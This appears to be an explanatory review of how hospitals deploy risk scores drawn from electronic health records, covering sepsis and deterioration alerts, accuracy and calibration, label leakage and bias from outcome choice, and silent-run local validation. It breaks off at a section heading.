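# Deploying risk prediction models from electronic health records at the bedside: use by clinicians, failures after deployment, and monitoring

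## Risk scores in the patient record: what they are and how they reach the bedside

A clinical risk score is a number that a model computes from a patient's record to rank or estimate the chance of a stated event, such as sepsis (a runaway response to infection that damages organs) in the next few hours or an unplanned return to hospital within a month of discharge. Some scores are probabilities, while others, such as the 0 to 100 Deterioration Index that the software company Epic supplies with its record system, only rank patients. Hospitals run these models inside or alongside the electronic health record, the database that holds vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders, diagnoses and notes. They choose an alert threshold, the score at or above which the system notifies someone.

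Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, trace bedside risk scores to a paper chart from 1997, on which nurses turned five vital signs into points and added them up. The case for such charts is that ward patients often have abnormal vital signs around 24 hours before they are transferred to intensive care or die, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, and staff sometimes miss these signs. Computers later did this arithmetic, which nurses sometimes got wrong or did late, and later models used much more of the record than anyone could add up by hand.

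Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, distinguish two terms that people often confuse. An early warning *score* is a number, while an early warning *system* also includes the rules about who must respond to that number and how. A hospital that buys a model gets the score but not the rules for responding to it.

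### From a measurement to a pager

In this invented example, a 64-year-old woman is on a surgical ward. At 2:00 a.m. a nurse counts 22 breaths a minute and takes her pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The ward is busy, so the nurse does not type the readings into the record until 2:40. Meanwhile, the laboratory measures her blood lactate, and its computer system sends the result to the record.

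The Deterioration Index recalculates every 15 minutes. At 2:45, the model collects the most recent value of each of its inputs. Some will be missing because nobody ordered the test, so the software fills in an older value, a typical value, or a marker that the result is absent. The model computes a score and writes it back to the record, where a separate rule compares it with the threshold. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 60 for the index at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which has run it since July 2020. If the woman's score is 60 or more, a message can go out at about 2:46.

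In this timetable, charting accounts for forty minutes of the delay and the 15-minute cycle for five. Updating the score more often, as a sepsis model at Duke University does every five minutes, would therefore shorten the delay very little. Arvelo and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of early warning scores on imminent events to delayed and inconsistent documentation, and they note that clinicians often recognize trouble before the scores indicate it.

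The last step is delivery. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found five common routes:

- an interruptive alert, which stops the user's work until someone answers or dismisses it
- a passive display on a dashboard or chart
- a worklist of the patients at highest risk
- a link to a ready-made set of orders
- a page or message to a particular team

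RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the last of these. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported that Deterioration Index alerts there go straight to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who respond when a ward patient may be deteriorating. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reported that the alert activates the team automatically in what appears to be the same program.

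### What the scores are for

A risk score is worth computing only if someone can do something about the event it predicts. The table lists the main hospital uses and the response each alert should prompt.

| Use | What the model predicts | What the alert should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Onset of sepsis, usually within hours | Bedside assessment, blood tests, earlier antibiotics and fluids |
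| Deterioration | Transfer to intensive care or death on the ward | A rapid response visit, closer monitoring, a higher level of care |
| Kidney injury | A sharp fall in kidney function | A review of fluids and of drugs that harm the kidneys, repeat blood tests |
| Readmission | An unplanned return, often within 30 days | Discharge planning, follow-up appointments, a call from a case manager |
| Suicide risk | A suicide attempt or death by suicide | A direct conversation about suicidal thoughts, a safety plan, mental health referral |
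| Mortality | Death during the stay or in the following months | A conversation about the patient's goals, palliative care where it fits |

The actions differ widely in urgency and cost. Antibiotics for sepsis are needed within hours, while a conversation about goals of care can wait until the right doctor is on duty. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), mistaken alerts can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after seeing too many.

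### From points to language models

The simplest scores still work like the 1997 chart. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by the Royal College of Physicians in London, gives points for each vital sign according to how far it is from normal. The woman on the surgical ward gets 2 points for breathing 22 times a minute. Suppose she also gets 1 each for an oxygen saturation of 94%, a temperature of 38.3°C, a systolic blood pressure of 108 and a pulse of 104. She gets none for being alert and breathing room air, so her total is 6. As Pospíšil and colleagues explain, a score of 5 or more typically brings closer monitoring, and 7 or more brings an urgent review or an emergency response. If her breathing rises to 25 breaths a minute, she gains one point and reaches the higher threshold. Anyone can check the sum, but the updated version, NEWS2, takes no account of her age, frailty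 or lactate.

Regression replaces the hand-picked points with weights that a computer estimates from past patients. In logistic regression, the usual form for a yes-or-no event, the model adds up the weighted inputs,

z = b₀ + b₁ × (respiratory rate) + b₂ × (lactate) + …

and converts the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the weight on lactate were 0.4, each extra unit of lactate would multiply the odds of the event by about 1.5. It would do so for every patient, whatever the other readings, unless the developers had added a term to let the effect vary.

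Tree ensembles do not have that restriction. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a patient's data (is lactate above 2? if so, is systolic pressure below 100?) and ends in an estimate. A gradient-boosted model adds together many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier trees. A fast pulse can then raise the estimate more in a patient whose blood pressure is low. eCART, a commercial deterioration score now in its fifth version, is a gradient-boosted model.

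More complex scores do not always perform better than simple ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health campuses. eCART had the highest AUROC, a measure of ranking in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at 0.895. NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, reached 0.829, higher than the Epic index at 0.808. The study's listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so eCART's first place should be treated with some caution. The affiliation is less reason to doubt that NEWS outperformed the Epic index, since AgileMD sells neither.

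Some hospitals also use neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of learned weights. Duke has used one, Sepsis Watch, since November 2018, and the University of California San Diego built another, a sepsis model called COMPOSER, into its Epic record.

All of these models work mainly from structured data (numbers and codes in fixed fields), but much of what clinicians know about a patient is written in sentences. Arvelo and colleagues tested how useful such text is for prediction by training a neural network on 1.5 million pager messages between Vanderbilt staff. They removed messages from the three hours before each first event to keep the model from just learning that an emergency was already under way. For predicting deterioration within 12 hours, the messages alone gave an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.773 for the Epic index and 0.797 for the two combined. The gain is modest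 and the test was retrospective, but the result suggests that the messages contained information missing from the vital signs.

Large language models take this further because they can read whole notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, published in 2025, describes COMPOSER-LLM. The original COMPOSER scores every patient, and when its prediction is uncertain, a language model searches the notes for signs of other conditions that look like sepsis. On 2,500 hospital encounters, the combined system found 72.1% of sepsis cases, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. It raised 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour, or about six a day on a full 30-bed ward. A prospective test gave similar accuracy, though accuracy alone does not show that patients fared better. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown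 and colleagues (2026) tried a different system at two academic medical centers. A language model writes a structured summary of how ill an emergency patient is, and that summary is then used to predict whether the patient will come back and need admission.

Epic's newest models, called Curiosity, work like language models but use coded medical events (diagnoses, medications, laboratory results) instead of prose. They learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They repeat this step to simulate possible futures for the patient, from which they can estimate the risk of a given event. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), versions with up to a billion parameters generally matched or beat single-purpose models across 78 tasks. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions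 and workflow automation* lists predicting readmission and stroke risk as intended uses. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (February 2026) still described the models as forthcoming.

### How widely hospitals use them

Predictive models are now common in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 69% used predictive models and 57% had them integrated with the patient record. On a separate question about uses, 70% said they used such tools to predict inpatients' risks, a category that includes sepsis and falls.

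The 57% in 2025 probably doesn't represent a drop from the 71% in 2024. These figures can't show a drop because the 2024 calculation left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 calculation counted them as non-users.

Hospitals most often get predictive models from the company that supplies their record system, so their choice of model often follows from a much earlier choice of record system. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% had some from that company, 68% had some from other firms and 55% had developed some themselves. With other characteristics held equal, hospitals that use Epic were 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive models than hospitals with other vendors, and members of multi-hospital systems were 24 points more likely than independent hospitals. The small rural hospitals that the US government designates as "critical access" were 8 points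 less likely to have them.

Older methods are still widely used. NEWS2 is the standard score for adult patients across NHS England. Of the 43 electronic warning systems that Rostam Niakan Kalhori and colleagues reviewed, only 11 used statistical or machine-learning prediction. The American survey doesn't measure how many hospitals use language models to score patients, because its list of uses for generative AI doesn't include risk prediction.

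### Accuracy in an example hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, of which 300 (3%) involve sepsis. It runs a sepsis model and counts each admission once, as flagged or not flagged.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags (180 of 300, or 60%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag (8,730 of 9,700, or 90%). Both measures group patients by whether they had sepsis, which is known only in hindsight.

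A nurse who receives an alert, by contrast, knows that the model flagged the patient and wants to know whether the patient has sepsis. The relevant measure is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event. Here it is 180 of 1,150, or about 16%. Staff must therefore assess between six and seven flagged patients, on average, to find one true case. This number is called the *number needed to evaluate*. The hospital gets about three flags a day, and a correct one about every two days.

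The PPV is only 16% despite the 90% specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 32 to 1. The 10% of them who are flagged in error are therefore a much larger group than the 60% of sepsis patients who are flagged correctly. PPV rises as the event becomes more common. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 28% if 6% of admissions had sepsis, and under 6% if 1% did. A flag in the example hospital is still informative, since it raises a patient's chance of sepsis from 3% to 16%, while the absence of one lowers it to 1.4%.

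The example is not unduly pessimistic. At the higher of the two thresholds that Edelson and colleagues examined, the Epic index had a PPV of 14.5% and a sensitivity of 24%, while eCART had a PPV of 23.3% and a sensitivity of 43%. They judged each score against the following 24 hours, whereas the example judges whole admissions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

All four of these measures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example hospital has 300 × 9,700 such pairs, or 2.91 million, so an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the patient with the event has the higher score in about 2.33 million of them. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of Epic's models and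 found AUROCs of 0.79 for deterioration, 0.76 for the end-of-life index, 0.70 for readmission and 0.65 for sepsis. Epic itself reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of the sepsis model.

A model's AUROC depends on the patient population and on how its scores are counted. The fifth version of eCART had an AUROC of 0.895 at Yale, in a comparison that sampled one score per hospital stay, and 0.834 in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a 2025 study that counted every score.

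A model that ranks patients well can still get their risks wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Suppose the model gives 500 admissions a risk of about 20%. If it is well calibrated, about 100 of them will have sepsis. If only 50 do, the model overstates the risk twofold, and a doctor who relies on the 20% will treat too many people. Halving every prediction would fix this without changing the AUROC, since the order of the patients stays the same. Scores like the Deterioration Index are not probabilities, so a hospital has to work out for itself what event rate corresponds to a score of 40 or 60.

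### From a correct flag to a patient who benefits

None of these metrics measures whether patients did better. For a model to improve a patient's outcome, five things have to go right in succession. The data that reach the model must be correct and recent. The prediction must be accurate enough and give staff information they don't already have. The alert must reach the right person while there is still time to act. That person must then act on it, and the action must be effective.

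The following numbers are made up to illustrate how quickly the benefit shrinks. The example hospital has 180 correct flags a year. Suppose half of them arrive before the team has started treatment, which leaves 90, and clinicians act on two-thirds of those, which leaves 60. If earlier treatment saves one life in every 20, the model prevents three deaths a year. A better model that raised sensitivity from 60% to 80% would prevent four, with everything else equal. Getting clinicians to act on every timely flag from the original model would prevent between four and five.

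A risk score can also fail to change care when the prediction is sound and staff are willing to act on it. At Duke, Epic's readmission model put high-risk patients on worklists that staff discussed with case managers. Amusa and colleagues report that an intervention was feasible for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges, because the hospital lacked the resources and had no clear course of action for the rest.

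## Choosing the decision and the outcome the score should predict

Duke had no course of action for some of the discharges that were flagged, and more accurate predictions would not have helped with those. A hospital can avoid this problem by describing the decision before it chooses a model. The description should specify whose decision will change, what that person will do differently and how soon, and why this should help the patients the model will flag.

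The goal "predict sepsis" specifies none of this. For the surgical ward in the earlier example, a usable version might be that when a patient who is not on antibiotics has a high score, the charge nurse examines her within 30 minutes, and the doctor on call decides within another hour whether to order blood cultures and start antibiotics. Patients already on antibiotics are outside the target group, so an alert about one of them is no use even if she has sepsis. The alert also has to come at least 90 minutes before treatment would otherwise have started, or it may not lead to earlier treatment.

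Different decisions about the same illness require different predictions. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) separates forecasting the onset of sepsis from forecasting how patients who already have it will fare. A doctor needs a forecast of onset to decide whether to start antibiotics, and a forecast of outcome to decide who gets the last intensive care bed.

### Timing and benefit

Sepsis models usually predict 4 to 24 hours ahead, according to the same review. A longer window gives staff more time to act but tends to produce more false alarms. Whether four hours is enough depends on how developers define the onset of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics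 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that most developers use. A model that gave four hours' warning would therefore have alerted them, on average, three hours after they wanted to begin treatment. The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians reading a vignette are probably more alert to sepsis than those on a busy ward. Still, the gap is large enough that a model could predict Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and alert clinicians too late.

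Earlier treatment also has to help the patients the alert flags. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. That figure is an average over patients with sepsis, but an alert also flags many patients who may not have it. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used two models to sort 34,087 patients by their likelihood of sepsis and of shock. About 40% fell into the "possible sepsis" group. Very few of them developed sepsis, and antibiotic timing made little difference to their outcomes. The timing was not randomized, and doctors tend to treat the sickest patients fastest, which can hide a real benefit. Still, the finding gives hospitals reason to consider whether an alert for this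 group should prompt antibiotics or only further assessment.

### Three definitions of sepsis

To train or test a model, developers must label every past patient as having had the outcome or not. No single blood test can determine whether someone had sepsis, so developers write a rule that a computer can apply to the record to assign the label.

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis if she has both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) gives a typical version. Infection counts as suspected if a clinician ordered a blood culture within 24 hours of giving antibiotics, or gave antibiotics within 72 hours after the culture. Organ dysfunction means that the SOFA score, which grades how badly the major organs are failing, changed within 72 hours of the suspicion. The first half of this definition depends on what clinicians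 do. A patient with an infection that nobody suspects has no culture and no antibiotics, so she counts as not having sepsis. An alert about her then counts as a false alarm, even though the hospital bought the model to find patients like her.

Two other definitions are common in the United States. SEP-1, from the federal agency that runs Medicare, is the basis for hospital quality reporting. It combines older criteria for inflammation (abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing or white cell count) with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is for tracking sepsis across populations. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction, which makes it more specific.

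Dutta and colleagues tested one model, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, against all three definitions. They had trained this gradient-boosted model on their own hospitals' data, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Between March and August 2024, it scored live patients every 15 minutes in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. This was a silent run, meaning that no clinician saw the scores, so they could not have affected anyone's care.

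| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest precision on Sepsis-3. Precision is another name for PPV and recall is another name for sensitivity, so the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes PPV over the whole range of sensitivities. PPV depends heavily on how many patients have sepsis and how many don't, as it did in the example hospital, while AUROC is unaffected by those numbers because it compares patients in one group to patients in the other.

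Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 20% of patients without sepsis. Its PPV is 10.7% if 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, but 4.6% if 1.2% do. To reach a PPV of 10.7% at the lower rate, it would have to wrongly flag only about 8% of patients without sepsis. The model at Mass General Brigham separated SEP-1 cases better, but not by enough to make up for their rarity.

A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC equal to the incidence. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times the incidence for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE. The three definitions rank in the same order by AUROC.

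It is less clear why SEP-1 cases were easiest to rank, but one likely reason is that SEP-1 is based largely on vital signs and laboratory results that are direct inputs to the model. Timing may also matter, because patients met SEP-1 a median of 5.8 hours after arrival but reached ASE onset after a median of only 1.7 hours, so the model had much less data before ASE onset.

The choice of patients affects the result as much as the choice of definition. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department without admission. Most of these patients were plainly not septic, and ranking them below the sick raises a model's AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. When Dutta and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department,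 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall figure is therefore of little use to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

The same named definition can be implemented in ways that produce different labels. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) compared several models under three implementations of Sepsis-3. The weakest model under the easiest implementation had a higher AUROC than the strongest model under the hardest one. A difference between the published AUROCs of two vendors' sepsis models may therefore reflect how each vendor defined the label rather than how well each model predicts.

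### Predictions that echo clinicians

Suppose the doctor on the surgical ward is worried about the 64-year-old woman and orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 3:10 a.m. At 3:15 the model recalculates the score with the new orders among its inputs, the score passes the threshold, and an alert goes out. At 5:00 a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and she now meets the definition of sepsis. The model would be credited with an hour and 45 minutes of warning, although the doctor had already acted on the same concern five minutes before the alert.

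Models can predict a lot from clinicians' actions alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only demographics, basic admission details and the first day's billing charges. These data showed that someone had ordered a lactate test but not the result, and they included no vital signs. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. The timing of a test can also be informative, because a test in the middle of the night usually means that somebody was worried about the patient. The paper cites earlier research in which patients with an abnormal white cell count were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour.

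A model that learned mainly from test orders can look more accurate than it is, and it can also mislead clinicians. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, she can rule the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which had antibiotics among its inputs. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and changed only which scores they counted:

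- With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before any sign that clinicians were acting (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity fell from 79% to 38% to 20% over the same three steps. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had made at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so for most patients the 20% sensitivity is the relevant figure for judging whether an alert could have helped.

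Some of the drop occurs because the record contains less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third steps, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that scarce data explain part of the loss and reliance on clinicians' actions explains some of the rest.

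These results apply only to version 1, which was still more widely used in May 2025, when Epic counted 125 health care organizations on version 1 and 78 on version 2, as Dutta and colleagues report. Version 2 is a different model, and its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 in a similar check at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). But version 2 still uses medication records, so the question remains open at each hospital that trains it.

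Dutta and colleagues ran the check at Mass General Brigham and concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinical recognition. When they removed scores from after the blood culture or antibiotic order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 and ASE did not fall at all. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics. Their main analysis already left out scores from after onset, so there could be very little left to remove. The AUROC did fall slightly for SEP-1, which dates onset from the patient's physiology.

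The lactate test is a more demanding check, because doctors often order it when they first suspect sepsis. In the Michigan study, it was the first sign of clinical action in 47% of sepsis cases. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if the restricted analysis contained a larger share of patients with sepsis, since that raises precision even when the model ranks patients less well. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than 0.47. Version 2 seems to provide some information that clinicians have not yet acted on, though less than its headline AUROC implies.

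In the extreme case, an input doesn't exist yet when the model has to make its prediction. Hospitals finalize diagnosis codes for billing after discharge, but research datasets include them with the rest of the data from the stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from these codes alone, with AUROCs of about 0.97. The codes for brain death and for a palliative care encounter were among the most informative. Of 92 published models built on one widely used public dataset or its predecessor to predict events within the same stay, 37 used such codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to choose the moment of prediction first, then check whether each input would have been in the record by then.

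A score that reflects what clinicians already suspect can sometimes be useful. If it picks up a ward nurse's worry from her orders, it could bring in a rapid response team that knows nothing about the patient. The hospital has to understand that the score works this way, and should judge it by what the team adds rather than by how early it flagged the patient.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label can also be wrong in a way that accuracy figures don't show. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the model predicted the next year's medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance claims and rise with illness.

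The model performed well by the usual checks. In a sample of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and the way the health system treats Black patients as likely reasons. The model correctly predicted these lower costs, but the program treated them as a sign of lower need.

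The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The models performed similarly on most measures, so a developer comparing accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

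A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Using any of these labels means assuming that the patients with the greatest need will gain most from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, which health systems replace with a prediction question because prediction is easier.

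### Risk under existing care

The best-known example of that substitution comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

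Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A doctor who followed the model would have sent them home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Suppose a hospital has admitted all its pneumonia patients, with the asthmatics going to intensive care.

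| | Deaths per 100 if admitted as usual | Deaths per 100 if sent home | Deaths that admission prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| No asthma | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The hospital's records contain only the first column, so a model trained on them ranks the asthmatics as safer. The decision to admit depends on the third column, where they come far ahead. In symbols, the model estimates

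P(death | patient's characteristics, usual care)

while the doctor needs

P(death | characteristics, sent home) − P(death | characteristics, admitted).

More records from the same hospital would not correct the error, because they would only make the first column more precise. A test on new patients would not reveal it either, since those patients would have received the same care. In the 2015 study, a newer model trained on data from the original project learned the same pattern about asthma and still had the highest AUROC of the five methods compared (0.86).

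Caruana and colleagues could see the problem because their model adds up a separate, visible contribution from each characteristic. They could set the contribution of asthma to zero, or have an expert make it positive. Either change relies on a clinician's judgment because the data can't supply the right value. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. In the original project, the investigators had rejected a more accurate neural network because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

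For some decisions, the score should predict risk under existing care. A deterioration alert that adds a rapid response visit is meant to find patients who will get worse despite the ward's usual care, and past records show which patients did. Using the score becomes dangerous when staff treat a low value as a reason to reduce care, such as by sending a patient home, moving her out of a monitored bed or delaying a check. If a surgical ward has always treated fevers quickly, few of its feverish patients will have developed sepsis, and a model trained there may give such patients low scores. The scores will do no harm as long as the ward keeps treating fevers quickly, but a nurse who delays treatment because of a low score is relying on an estimate of the risk with quick treatment.

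## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients before anyone sees it

A model's published accuracy comes from other hospitals, which have their own mix of patients, definition of the outcome, and habits of testing and charting. A hospital has to test the model on its own wards to find out how it will perform there, a step known as local validation. Part of this work can use old records, but a silent run on current patients, with the predictions hidden from clinicians, is more informative.

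*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the first live patients. Clinicians did not see these scores, so they harmed nobody. The live patients differed from the development patients in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of live patients.

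### Steps in a local validation

The hospital starts by defining the cohort of patients for the test, which should match the patients the model will score in practice. At Mass General Brigham, for example, Dutta and colleagues got a much lower AUROC when they left out emergency patients who went home. The rule for including a patient should also use only what the record contains at the time of scoring. A team working from old records can easily get this wrong, for instance by keeping only patients who stayed at least two days, when nobody knows on the first evening how long a patient will stay.

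Some patients will already have sepsis when the model first scores them. The hospital can reasonably leave them out of the test, since no alert could have warned anyone beforehand, but it should report how many there were.

Next, the hospital settles on the outcome label and model version. If the model can learn from local data, the hospital trains it on past patients and tests it on later ones, so that the test includes no stays used in training. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for training version 2 of its sepsis model, according to Patel and colleagues. Clinicians should also read a sample of charts, because automated rules for identifying sepsis don't always match doctors' judgments.

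During the silent run, the software stores every score with its inputs and the time a clinician would have received it. The exact time matters because a live model can use only results that the laboratory has already released. If a nurse draws blood at 2:00 and the laboratory releases the result at 3:10, old records may list the result under 2:00. A test that uses those records to calculate a score for 2:15 would then give the model information it would not have had. Once the patients' outcomes are known, the hospital matches them to the scores.

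Silent runs of deterioration models have lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. Whether that is long enough depends on how many events occur. The example hospital with 300 sepsis cases a year would see about 110 in 4.4 months. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be roughly

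0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 110) = 0.60 ± 0.09,

or 51% to 69%. A one-month run would contain 25 cases, and the interval would stretch from 41% to 79%. The problem is worse for smaller groups of patients. A group that accounts for 15% of the cases would contribute about 16 of them in 4.4 months, with an interval from 36% to 84%. A hospital of this size can learn from a silent run whether the model basically works, but it will need old records, or a much longer run, to compare groups.

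*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on how to conduct or report silent trials. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the research collaboration Project CANAIRI is developing guidelines, and that its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

### A technical set-up at Stanford

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, described the software that Stanford uses to run its own models inside Epic. The main difficulty is that the training data and the live data sit in different places. Researchers train models on a data warehouse, a copy of the records that other software has cleaned and rearranged. A live model needs current values, which exist only in the database that Epic itself runs on. A silent run works as follows:

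1. A trigger starts the model. It can be an event, such as a doctor signing an order, or a timer that goes off every 15 minutes for all the patients on a unit.
2. The software requests the patient's current data from Epic and translates them into the form the model saw in training.
3. The model computes a score. In normal use the software would send it back to the patient's record, but in a silent run it doesn't.
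4. The software saves the score, the inputs, the time and the patient's identifier in a separate database.
5. A second program, the "label extractor", checks on a schedule whether the outcome is known yet and attaches it to the saved score. For a readmission model, this means waiting 30 days after discharge.
6. A dashboard shows accuracy overall and by patient group, along with changes in the inputs over time.

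Corbin and colleagues tested twelve models that predict, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. They used records from 2015 to 2021 first, then ran the models silently for five weeks in early 2023. All twelve had a lower AUROC in the silent run. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, whose AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop in all twelve.

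The researchers suggest that patients and practice may have changed since 2021, that some data in the warehouse may not have been available at the time of prediction, and that the translation between the two databases was imperfect. They can't say how much each contributed. They recommend that hospitals base the final decision to launch on figures from the silent run.

### What the hospital should measure

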